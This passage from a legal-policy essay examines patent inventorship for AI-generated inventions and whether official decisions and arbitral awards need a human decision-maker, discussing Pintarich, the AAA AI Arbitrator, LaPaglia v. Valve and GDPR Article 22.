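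The USPTO's comparison with laboratory equipment does not settle much. The office supports it with an old case about Samuel Morse, who took advice from scientists and was still the inventor of his telegraph. But Morse put the pieces together himself. If one of the scientists had handed him a finished design, Morse would have had a weak case for being its inventor. Neither guidance document binds the courts, and 商傳媒 reported in November 2026 that judges had not yet ruled on the new approach.

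### Recognising that an output is valuable

Under the 2024 guidance, recognition was necessary but usually not sufficient. At least one inventor has to recognise and appreciate the invention, because an accident that nobody notices is not a conception. If an AI system generates a list of molecules that nobody reads, none of them has been invented. However, a person who merely recognises an output as an invention is "not necessarily" an inventor, particularly if its properties and usefulness would be apparent to anyone with ordinary skill.

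The 2025 guidance has no rule about recognition, so the answer has to come from the definition of conception. The better view is that recognition alone is not conception. Courts test for conception partly by whether a person can describe the invention in full detail. A chemist who has read the system's answer can describe the molecule that way, but so can anyone who has read somebody else's patent. Examiners presume that the named inventor is the right one, however, so a chemist who only recognized the molecule may well get a patent and keep it until someone challenges it in court.

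The best argument for granting a patent to a person who validates an AI's output comes from accidental discoveries. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, opened a cylinder of gas that had stopped flowing and found a white powder that nobody had designed. He investigated it, found that heat and chemicals hardly affected it, and received the patent on what became Teflon. The Patent Act covers a person who "invented or discovered" something, and it is hard to see why finding a valuable substance in a cylinder should count for more than finding one in an AI's output.

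The cases differ in how much was left to find out. Plunkett had an unlabelled powder and had to discover what it was and what it could do. An AI system that names a molecule, explains how it works and ranks it first out of a thousand leaves the chemist very little to discover. If the system instead produces ten thousand structures with no indication of their use, and she shows by experiment that one of them kills bacteria, her claim is much closer to Plunkett's. The 2024 guidance's remark about apparent properties supports this distinction, and it would be a sensible rule for courts to adopt.

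### If the spanning-tree algorithm had been a drug

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 23 November 2026) presents a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three authors' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The authors verified the result, then simplified and clarified it.

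They could not have patented the algorithm itself, no matter who conceived it. American law excludes abstract ideas, including mathematical methods, from patents, although a specific technical use of one can qualify. Courts also apply the exclusion to commercial calculations. Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*, reports a September 2026 Federal Circuit decision against claims on calculating profitability.

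Suppose instead that the output had been a new malaria drug, and three researchers had made the same honest statement about it. They could not claim the choice of problem as their contribution, because everyone in the field wants a malaria drug, just as everyone in algorithms research wanted a faster spanning-tree algorithm. Nor could they claim clarifying the result, because that means explaining an invention that already exists.

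Verification is a slightly stronger basis for claiming inventorship of a drug than of a proof. A reader who checks a proof adds confidence in it but doesn't change the proof or its validity. Reading cannot establish that a molecule is safe in humans, so the researchers' tests would produce new knowledge. Under the AZT case, however, producing that knowledge does not make them inventors of the molecule.

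Their best chance of a patent is to simplify the molecule. If they saw that it would work without one of its side chains, they conceived the smaller molecule and could patent that. They would still have no claim to the original, which a competitor could sell if it worked equally well.

So under American law the main invention probably has no inventor. In 2024 an examiner who found such a statement in the file should have rejected the claim to the original molecule. In 2025 the examiner starts by presuming that the three named people are the inventors, but their statement would be strong evidence against that. A German examiner would probably accept all three, as long as they named themselves on the form and described the AI as a tool. The German court left open whether starting a search and checking its result makes someone an inventor.

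### Inventions without an inventor

The three authors lost nothing by being candid about the AI's part in their paper. The main objection to the rule is that researchers with a drug to patent could lose the patent by being equally candid. If they say that the AI conceived the drug, a valuable invention has no legal inventor and anyone may copy it. If they claim the idea as their own, they will probably get the patent, partly because it is hard to prove who conceived something. Thaler was refused a patent after telling the patent office that he had contributed nothing, whereas a less scrupulous applicant with the same container would have named himself as the inventor.

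This problem is growing. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) describes AI agents as active participants in drug discovery, chip design and materials research, producing inventions faster than patent offices can define who owns them. Even applicants who contributed a good deal cannot be sure it was enough. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) says buyers should treat this uncertainty as a separate risk when they value an invention.

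Under the German approach, applicants have no need to lie. Some person will always have influenced the result, so they can truthfully name that person even if they believe the AI did most of the work. But this works only because the approach requires so little of an inventor that the word loses most of its meaning. It also depends on the court's belief in 2024 that no system works without human preparation or influence. That is still literally true of the spanning-tree paper, since somebody had to run the model, but "minimal human intellectual intervention" is a weak justification for a twenty-year monopoly.

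Defenders of the human conception requirement can reply that society can achieve the purposes of patents without granting them. One purpose is disclosure, because an applicant must publish how the invention works. Khanna, Putterman and Song published their algorithm without any prospect of a patent, as academics generally do. A company might prefer secrecy, but anyone who can buy a drug can analyse the molecule.

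The other purpose is incentive, and the objection is stronger here than it was for pictures. Thinking of a molecule may now cost very little, but testing it on thousands of patients can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies will pay for that if a competitor can sell the same pill the day after approval. Drug law already partly answers this objection. In the United States, when a company wins approval for a new chemical drug, rivals generally cannot rely on its trial data for five years, even if the drug has no patent or inventor. A legislature could lengthen that period for drugs without a human inventor, or governments could pay for the trials. A company can also patent what its own staff conceived, such as a dose or a way of manufacturing the drug.

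This reply is fairly convincing for medicines, although five years is much less than most patented drugs get. It is less convincing for a battery material or a chip design, which has no approval process that could trigger such a period. The defenders would need a new kind of right for these inventions, or have to accept that some expensive machine-made ones go undeveloped.

They can also point to the danger of "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity", which the USPTO gave in 2024 as one reason for its approach. A company with enough computing power might otherwise claim every promising molecule in a field before anyone else had started work. But patent law also guards against this by requiring that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person in the field. If any chemist could get the same molecule by asking a public model the same plain question, an examiner could reject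 it as obvious without considering who conceived it. If finding it took a year and a specially built system, a patent might be justified even though no human had the idea. Obviousness seems a better test than conception of whether the public gets anything in return for the monopoly, but American courts cannot drop the need for a human inventor while the Patent Act requires an "individual".

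## The view that a person must take the decision: officials, judges and arbitrators

For official decisions and arbitral awards, it matters who decided, not who first thought of refusing a benefit or awarding damages. Patents differ because they depend on who had the idea. On the traditional view, a machine may even draft the reasons, much as a clerk would, as long as the responsible official, judge or arbitrator makes the decision.

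In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court took the view that a person must make sentencing decisions. Judges there may consider an algorithm's risk score, but it cannot be the determinative factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The GDPR contains a broader right against solely automated decisions. Huq (2020) discusses both in *A Right to a Human Decision* and finds that no jurisdiction has clearly justified such a right.

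Defenders of this view appeal mainly to respect for the person judged, the authority that the law gives to particular people, and the need for someone to answer for the outcome.

### Respect for the person judged

Suppose an agency stops a woman's housing benefit because a man has apparently moved in with her. The argument from respect has three premises. The first is that she is entitled to give her side of the story and have the agency take it seriously. The second is that taking it seriously requires somebody who understands what losing her home would mean and is open to changing their mind. The third is that no machine can do this, however accurate its predictions. If all three are true, an automated decision to stop her benefit wrongs her even when it is correct.

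In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) come close to arguing that a person must take the decision. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which enthusiasts for algorithms overlook when they point out how badly humans decide.

Advocates often put the argument in terms of dignity. Huq considers that word too vague to settle anything without a fuller theory, and cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses. He looks at what a person loses when a machine decides. She may feel powerless because she had no part in the decision. She may also want to correct a fact, or to ask for an exception that the rule does not mention. He also considers accuracy, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and wider effects on society. In his view, none of these provides a general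 justification for a right to a human decision.

Huq argues in part that people choose a system's data, train it and adjust it, so hardly any decision is purely a machine's. A right to a human decision therefore has to mean a right to human judgment after the machine has classified the person. Huq asks why judgment at that stage should matter more than the designers' earlier judgment. Without a good answer, he thinks, the right amounts to something like an aesthetic preference.

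A fairly good answer is that the designers had never heard of this woman and could not have known that the man at her address is her brother, who is staying for six weeks after an operation. Somebody has to look at her case after she has explained this, but the reviewer may not have to be human. The tools that Huq wrote about in 2020 mostly classified people from fixed data and could not take in an unexpected reply. Current AI systems can read her letter, ask for the hospital's discharge papers and notice that the rule on partners does not apply to brothers. The premise that a machine cannot consider her reasons is therefore much weaker than it was.

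The remaining argument is that a person should have to submit only to the judgment of somebody who could one day be in her place. Many people feel this strongly about prison sentences, and it is hard to see what evidence would change their minds, but few feel it about the interest on a late tax payment. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. A right based on that preference would then lose its support, though that doesn't make it illegitimate in the meantime. Shany (2023) lists broad political support, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem, among the ways that people have justified new human rights in practice.

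A bigger difficulty for the argument is that a human decision often involves very little attention. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for contested unemployment benefits. An AI system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would then sign the ruling or revise it, and the department would investigate any disagreement. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would leave the decision with a human but give the referee too little time to properly consider the claimant's case.

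Huq's article describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got help when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. She needed someone willing to find the error and able to correct it. An effective right of appeal would have given her that, even if a machine had made the original decision.

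Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on all counts, including dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster people's agency. That is perhaps too harsh when the stakes are as high as a prison sentence. But for most benefit and tax decisions, respect seems to give people a good claim to a proper hearing and a much weaker claim to a human decision-maker.

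### Authority that only the appointed person holds

The argument from authority rests on the fact that legal powers belong to particular people, not on attitudes to machines. A statute may give a tax commissioner the power to cancel interest, and an arbitration agreement gives the power to rule to whoever the parties appoint. The second premise is that the holder of such a power cannot pass it to somebody else without permission. The third is an assumption that a holder who issues a machine's output without reaching any conclusion about it has not used the power. On this view, the output has no legal effect even if it is right, just as a flawless judgment has no legal effect if its writer has no power to decide the case.

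This argument is strong on current law, but it does little to show what the law should be, because a legislature can give the power to a machine. Australia's Business Names Registration Act of 2011 already lets computer programs make decisions that count as the agency's own. Where no such provision exists, the argument can have harsh results, as it did for one Australian taxpayer.

### *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*

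Joseph Pintarich did not file four years of tax returns on time. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed about A$1,157,000, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel, or "remit", all the interest.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) records that Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who was handling the request, then spoke to Pintarich by phone. Celantano noted that Pintarich was to pay the tax itself in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich, however, recalled Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He had asked for that in writing so that he could take it to the bank.

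Celantano then keyed some details into one of the office's template letters. The computer generated a letter bearing a Deputy Commissioner's name, and the office sent it from another location before Celantano had read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich gave the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day.

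When Pintarich's accountant asked in February whether the matter was closed, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the request about interest. In May the office refused most of the request and demanded another A$344,604.90 within fourteen days. It later told Pintarich that it had issued the earlier letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest. Pintarich sued, arguing that the letter had already cancelled nearly all the interest, so the office had no power left to decide otherwise.

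Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that, on the letter's natural reading, the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. But they ruled against him because, in their view, a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. The letter was the outward expression, but nobody had reached the conclusion. Celantano had not decided whether to cancel the interest, partly because he thought he could not approve more than A$75,000, although his authorisation had no limit. No other official had considered the request. The office had therefore never decided to cancel the interest and was free to refuse.

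At the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to rely on contract or on estoppel, a rule that can hold people to statements others have relied on. When he tried to, the court refused permission because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised these points at trial. He also had to pay the office's legal costs.

Justice Kerr dissented. The majority had taken its test from a refugee tribunal case in which the member had plainly made up his mind and the dispute was over when his decision became final. Kerr accepted that the test describes how people usually make decisions, but he thought it was fast becoming "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but Celantano's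 letter passed because he was responsible for the case, had the authority and meant to send a letter. Kerr thought the position was the same as if Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a mistake in it and signed it unread.

The lack of a human decision cost Pintarich about A$345,000 and cost the tax office nothing. Pintarich couldn't have known that Celantano had not read the letter, but the office could have prevented the problem by having Celantano read it. Kerr pointed out that the bank might also have suffered, since it had lent money on the understanding that the payment would clear the debt. People usually defend the requirement of a human decision as a protection for citizens against the state, but here the state used it to avoid being bound by its own letter.

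The tax office sent Pintarich three further statements between the letter and the payment, all showing a growing balance, and argued that these should have warned him. But somebody with a letter giving a payout figure could reasonably think that the statements had not yet been updated to reflect it.

The best argument for the majority is that tax belongs to the public. If a faulty template cancelled ten thousand debts overnight, it would be strange to hold that the tax office had decided to cancel them all. Kerr's approach would not necessarily make such mistakes permanent. He noted that an authority can sometimes treat a legally defective decision as no decision and decide again, though the Deputy Commissioner had chosen not to argue this. The authority would have to identify a legal defect in what it did, and could not escape the decision simply because an official was not thinking about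 it. That seems fairer, since only the official knows what he was thinking.

A legislature could also provide that only the person affected may rely on the absence of a human decision. Pintarich would then have kept his settlement, while somebody who received a refusal that no person had considered could still have it set aside. The public would bear the cost of faulty templates, but it also employs the people who write them.

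The program in this case used a form letter with blanks and was far simpler than AI. The majority expected such cases to be rare, which Kerr doubted. If an agency's officials sent thousands of AI-written letters without reading them, many more such cases would arise.

### How the AI arbitrator works

Arbitration avoids part of this problem, because the parties can agree in advance on how much of the work a machine may do. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* depends on such an agreement. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the system learned from more than 1,500 construction awards. A case goes through the following steps:

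1. Both sides opt in, either in their contract or after the dispute has arisen.
2. They file their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system proposes a list of possible conflicts of interest for them to review, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*, and an arbitrator with training in the tool joins the case.
3. The parties check the system's summaries of their claims and documents. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes the parties as "the first level of human oversight".
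4. The system writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The parties comment on it, and the arbitrator reads it together with their comments.
5. The arbitrator edits the system's summary of the key issues, and then gives feedback on its analysis of them. The parties don't see this analysis.
6. The system drafts an award with references to the evidence. The arbitrator can revise the draft or reject it, and then signs and issues the final award.

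The American Arbitration Association describes who decides in two different ways. On its website, it assures users that the AI makes no case decisions and that a human arbitrator always determines the outcome. Under its *AI Arbitrator Rules*, however, both parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case", which the arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. The wording of the rules seems more accurate. It is also safer for the winning party, because a losing party that agreed to a preliminary decision by AI would find it hard to object to the AI making one.

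Demand was slow at first. Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026) reports that the service had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. Courts therefore had no award from it to consider by then. The association has since opened the service to two-party commercial disputes, again on documents alone.

### What the signature adds

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association began to offer the same AI without the arbitrator. Its Resolution Simulator gives one party a simulated decision in a construction dispute, using what the association describes as the same reasoning and analysis (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Even if the simulated decision is right in every detail, it is only information, because the other side never agreed to obey it and nobody with the power to bind them has adopted it.

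A signed award has much greater effect. In the United States, the winner can ask a court to confirm it, and can then collect the money as if a court had given judgment. Many countries have adopted the United Nations model law on arbitration, which requires an award to be in writing and signed by the arbitrator. The New York Convention requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign awards, with a few exceptions. A winner who relies on the convention must produce the authenticated award or a certified copy.

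The New York Convention contains no express requirement that an arbitrator be human, probably because nobody in 1958 thought it necessary. But a court may refuse to enforce an award if the tribunal or the procedure did not match the parties' agreement or, if they had no agreement on the point, the law of the country where the arbitration took place. A court may also refuse if enforcement would violate its own country's public policy. An award made by a machine alone would invite objections on both grounds. French law, for instance, allows only natural persons to act as arbitrators in domestic cases, so the parties' consent to a machine would not be enough in those cases.

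The signature therefore answers the objection that no arbitrator made the award. It also makes the award look like any other, so an enforcing court would ordinarily have no reason to ask how much of the text came from a machine. But the signature does not prove that the arbitrator thought about the case. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* warns that the safeguard depends on how actively arbitrators examine the underlying documents, and questions how they can do so while saving time.

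The association's rules require a human to review and validate the AI's decision, so an arbitrator who signed without reading it would have departed from the agreed procedure. A losing party could rely on that departure but would have difficulty proving it.

### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

John LaPaglia faced this difficulty in the first American case about an award allegedly written with AI. The AI was ChatGPT, an ordinary chatbot, and nobody had agreed to its use. LaPaglia had bought computer games on Steam, Valve's platform, and claimed that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had made him overpay by an estimated $3,266.72. An arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected it in January 2025.

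LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He objected that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, refused to hear relevant evidence and outsourced the role of arbitrator to AI. His evidence of AI use was circumstantial. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* reports his allegations that Saydah had spoken of using AI to write articles and had wanted to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos Islands. Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, notes that the 29-page award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. None of this is strong evidence, and many arbitrators have written that much in about the same time without AI.

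According to Esports Legal News (2025), LaPaglia argued that a court must set aside any award if the arbitrator outsourced the decision to AI. This applies the argument from authority to a contract, in that the parties gave Saydah the power to decide and he had no right to delegate it.

No court has ruled on that argument in his case. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. A federal court can hear such a petition only if it raises a question of federal law or, where the parties come from different states, if more than $75,000 is at stake. The award had given LaPaglia nothing, and even tripled, his damages claim came to only $9,800.16. He argued that his lawyers' fees would bring the total above $75,000, but the judge held that she could not consider the original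 dispute behind the award. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

In *Pintarich*, the official testified that he had not made a decision, and the court believed him. LaPaglia had no such testimony, and American courts place the burden of proof on the party attacking an award. If arbitrators rarely admit to letting a machine decide, a rule against it will rarely help the losing side. The jurisdictional limit adds a difficulty for consumers with small claims, who may have to take the question to a state court.

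### Somebody who answers for the outcome

Even a reader who thinks that machines decide well might want a human in charge in case something goes wrong. Defenders of this view argue that somebody should have to explain a wrong decision, correct it and, in a bad case, suffer for it. They add that a machine cannot suffer for anything, and conclude that a person must have taken the decision. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* promises that accountability "stays human" and that the arbitrator is responsible for catching the AI's errors.

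An organisation can also explain its decisions, correct its mistakes and pay compensation, so the need for responsibility does not by itself show that a person must take the decision. When a bank's computer charges the wrong fee, the customer wants the bank to refund it and has no interest in finding an employee to blame. The argument must also assume that individual responsibility adds something, for example that officials take more care over refusals that carry their names.

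Arbitrators are responsible for their decisions only in a limited sense. American law generally protects them, like judges, from lawsuits over their rulings, and courts will not usually set aside an award just because it is wrong. An arbitrator mainly risks her reputation, although that matters because she depends on appointments for work.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a more serious problem, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person who had little control over a failure takes the blame for it and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

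Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but could not recognise somebody crossing outside a crosswalk, and spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as various other things. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, after 19 minutes in which she had not needed to do anything. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, which settled with the victim's family.

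The driver was at fault for not watching the road. But a company that asks somebody to sit idle for hours and then react in a fifth of a second has designed a job in which failure is likely. Chiodo and colleagues sort such failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface between human and machine, the human, and outside pressures. They find causes of the crash in all five, so blaming it on human error is misleading.

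### Three kinds of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues also use the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation, to describe precisely how much control a person has. An oracle machine is a program that can stop at certain points, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their version, the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to halt the program does not count.

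In *trivial monitoring*, the machine makes no real queries to the person. The person can stop the machine but cannot otherwise change its output, like a driver who can only accept or reject the single route a navigation system offers. Mathematically, the output is a function of the input alone. In an *endpoint action*, the machine makes one real query at the end and the person's answer becomes the output, as when the driver picks from several routes. Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction. In an *involved interaction*, which corresponds to a Turing reduction, the machine can make any number of real queries and use each answer in later steps. For example, the driver might work with the navigation system to plan the journey, from the time of departure to the number of stops.

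In principle, answering twenty yes-or-no questions can amount to making one choice from a list of 2²⁰ routes, or just over a million. This mathematical equivalence does not account for human limits, because most people can answer twenty questions but nobody could use such a list.

Under this classification, the referee in Nevada performs an endpoint action because he can rewrite the recommended ruling. An arbitrator using the association's service can change the issues, the analysis and the award, so hers is an involved interaction if the system actually acts on her comments. Celantano fits none of the three categories because he supplied the input and had no part in what followed.

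Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interactions where possible, because each real query reveals a little of the machine's reasoning. A single black box becomes a chain of smaller ones, with a recorded question and answer between them. But it becomes harder to tell which contribution caused a mistake as the chain gets longer. If the arbitrator dropped an issue in the second step and the AI misread a contract in the third, both may have contributed to a wrong award. With a single approval at the end, it is obvious who approved. The paper therefore describes an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it.

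"Unavoidable" is probably too strong. The paper defines its three setups mathematically, but it argues for the trade-off in ordinary prose and does not prove it. The trade-off also concerns tracing causes, and courts can assign responsibility without doing that. The paper's own example is a series of British cases about workers who developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could establish whose fibres had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure. (Parliament soon went further and let victims recover the full amount from any of them.)

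It is also doubtful that a single approval makes responsibility clearer. The approval makes it easy to name someone, but the Uber case suggests that this may be the person who could do least about the failure.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of human decisions can accept nearly all of this. Elish argues that people take the blame for things they could not control, and one remedy is to give them control. An arbitrator has control if she can spend a week on a draft, discard it and start again, or decline the appointment. If she then signs an award she has not read, it is fair to blame her. Removing her would not make the blame fairer either, because the software's developer, the company that sold it and the organisation that used it might dispute who was at fault without anyone being held responsible.

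Supporters of this view can add that an arbitrator, unlike a company's compensation fund, can explain the decision as her own. To do so honestly, she must have examined the AI's reasons and accepted them, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* accordingly describes her as responsible for the reasoning as well as the result. A referee who has only five minutes can truthfully report only that he saw nothing wrong, which offers some reassurance but does little to explain the decision.

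This reply is convincing for people who have real power over the outcome. It also limits the argument, since it would be unfair to make anyone else answer for a decision just because the law requires a human name on it. Where the named person lacks that power, the organisation that chose the system and set the workload should answer. Chiodo and colleagues similarly want the law to stop companies from using a human as a shield, except where that person was malicious or seriously negligent. On the same principle, the Australian tax office would have had to stand by its letter, since it had chosen the template and let the letter go out unread.

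## The view that human review is needed only for some outcomes

Supporters of a graduated rule would let a machine grant what people ask for, and send refusals, discretionary judgments and contested cases to a person. They argue that a claimant who gets everything she asked for has no mistake to correct and nobody to blame, so nearly all the reasons for wanting an official to decide her case apply only if she is refused.

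A rule that requires human review only for unfavourable outcomes makes human validation a condition of denying a right, not of having it. If the agency forgets to involve an official, its refusals are invalid but its grants stand. The Australian tax office could not have used this rule against Pintarich, because the letter it did not want to be bound by was in his favour.

### Why a refusal should need more than a grant

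The most practical argument is that limiting review gives caseworkers more time for unclear claims. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 housing benefit claims a year, and its staff have 16,000 hours to check them. If they check every claim, each one gets just under ten minutes. If the system pays 85,000 clear claims without review, the remaining 15,000 get more than an hour each, which is long enough to call a claimant and ask, for example, who else lives at her address.

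Wrongly refusing benefits and wrongly paying them also harm different parties. A family wrongly refused benefits may lose its home before an appeal succeeds, while a state that wrongly pays one family loses a sum that is tiny relative to its budget. Criminal courts make a similar distinction when they require much stronger proof to convict than to acquit.

Discretionary decisions need a separate argument, because they may well be favourable. A court can check whether a tenant's income is below a limit, since that question has one right answer. But if a machine decides whether to cancel the interest owed by a taxpayer who fell ill, it is hard to show that it chose wrongly, because several answers are defensible. Supporters therefore rely on the argument from authority, but only where the law leaves something to decide. One drawback of human review in these cases is that forty officials may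 treat forty similar taxpayers less consistently than one system would.

When someone contests a decision, they have usually raised a fact or an argument that it left out. Even if the AI system that made the decision can understand the objection, there is good reason to involve a human, because the same system may well repeat its mistake.

### When a grant harms somebody else

Granting a right often hurts someone, although the graduated rule is based on the assumption that it doesn't. When an examiner grants a patent, for example, every competitor loses the freedom to make the product, whereas an applicant who is refused one loses a monopoly but can usually still sell the product. If only one of these two decisions needs human review, it should probably be the grant.

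Scarce benefits cause a similar problem. If a city has ten flats for forty applicants, each grant makes a refusal more likely for someone else, and no official can review the thirty refusals properly without reopening the ten grants. In arbitration, every award in favour of one side goes against the other, so a graduated rule would send practically all awards to a human arbitrator.

Each wrongful grant costs taxpayers a little, but if the system wrongly pays 2% of those 85,000 clear claims at €400 a month, the total is about €8 million a year. Refused claimants have a motive to complain, but people who receive too much have little reason to report it, and many will not know. An agency that automates its grants therefore has to look for its own mistakes, for example by having officials check a random sample.

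A wrongful grant can also hurt the person who receives it. Suppose the system overlooks part of a tenant's income and pays her €400 a month for fourteen months, after which the agency demands €5,600 back. If it had refused her at the start, she might have found a cheaper flat and would not owe this money. The harm depends on the repayment rules. The British government can recover overpayments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, even if its own error caused them. German social law generally protects a recipient who has spent the money in good faith. California forbids a health plan to withdraw authorisation for a treatment that the provider has already carried out in good faith. Automatic approval is therefore safer to rely on in Germany or California than in Britain.

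Finally, an agency can refuse people without calling it a refusal. It can pay €250 to somebody who asked for €400, or keep asking for more documents. If refusals take up an official's time and delays do not, managers have a reason to prefer delays.

Supporters can answer most of these objections by looking at a decision's effect instead of its label. A person would have to decide whenever the outcome leaves an identifiable individual or company worse off than if they had received what they asked for. Partial grants and long delays would count as such outcomes. Routine benefit payments would still go through automatically, but a person would decide on patents, scarce flats and awards. Debts from mistaken payments need a different remedy, such as a limit on what the agency can take back.

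### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law once distinguished explicitly between grants and refusals. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for instance, their creditworthiness or performance at work. A company could still make an automated decision about a contract if it granted the person's request. If it did not, it needed safeguards, such as a chance for the person to explain their point of view. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, dropped this distinction.

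Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision has legal effects if it changes somebody's rights or duties, as a tax assessment does. The GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects. Article 22(1) is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice treated it in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

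Article 22 of the GDPR appears to cover decisions that grant a benefit as well as those that deny one. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list both entitlement to housing benefit and denial of it as examples of legal effects. On the day the EU adopted the GDPR, it also adopted a directive on police data that restricts automated decisions with an "adverse" legal effect. The legislators evidently knew how to limit a rule to adverse effects, and they did not do so in Article 22.

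The second paragraph contains three exceptions. An organisation may decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Under the third paragraph, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A machine can therefore refuse a loan by itself, as long as the applicant can ask for a human to review the refusal.

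The fourth paragraph restricts decisions, including favourable ones, based on sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, the organisation needs safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Under these rules, a bank customer may have a clearer right to human intervention than a benefit claimant. A claimant has no contract with the agency and can hardly consent freely when it controls her rent money, so the agency will normally need a statute. But the third paragraph does not cover decisions that a statute authorises. The preamble recommends human intervention for these decisions too, but it is not binding by itself, so the claimant's right depends largely on what the national parliament wrote.

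Article 22 also does not make human involvement a precondition in the strict sense. An organisation that breaks it risks a fine and claims for compensation, but the GDPR does not make the decision void. National law determines whether the decision stands.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's data laws. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a statement that organisations may take solely automated decisions, but only in the same three situations. It would also have widened the contract exception, so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

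*Beyond Simplification*, by the digital rights network EDRi, sets out the main objections from civil society. EDRi argued that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It expected automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The first half of this objection seems overstated. A rule that forbids something except in three situations forbids the same things as a rule that allows it only in those situations. The new wording might even have been clearer, since it did not present a prohibition as a right. EDRi could reply that courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more broadly.

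The objection to the contract exception is much stronger. If a company has to show that only a machine could do the job, the exception covers very little, because a person can nearly always decide on a loan or a job application, just more slowly. Without that test, almost any online lender could rely on the exception. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human review afterwards, but fewer would have a person involved beforehand. The change would matter much less for housing benefit, where there is no contract.

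The member states, which negotiate such laws in the Council of the EU, soon began to undo the change. In February the presidency, which drafts their compromises, circulated a first version, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi welcomed the fact that the weakening of Article 22 was "no longer present". Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) was slightly more cautious, saying that the change appeared to have gone.

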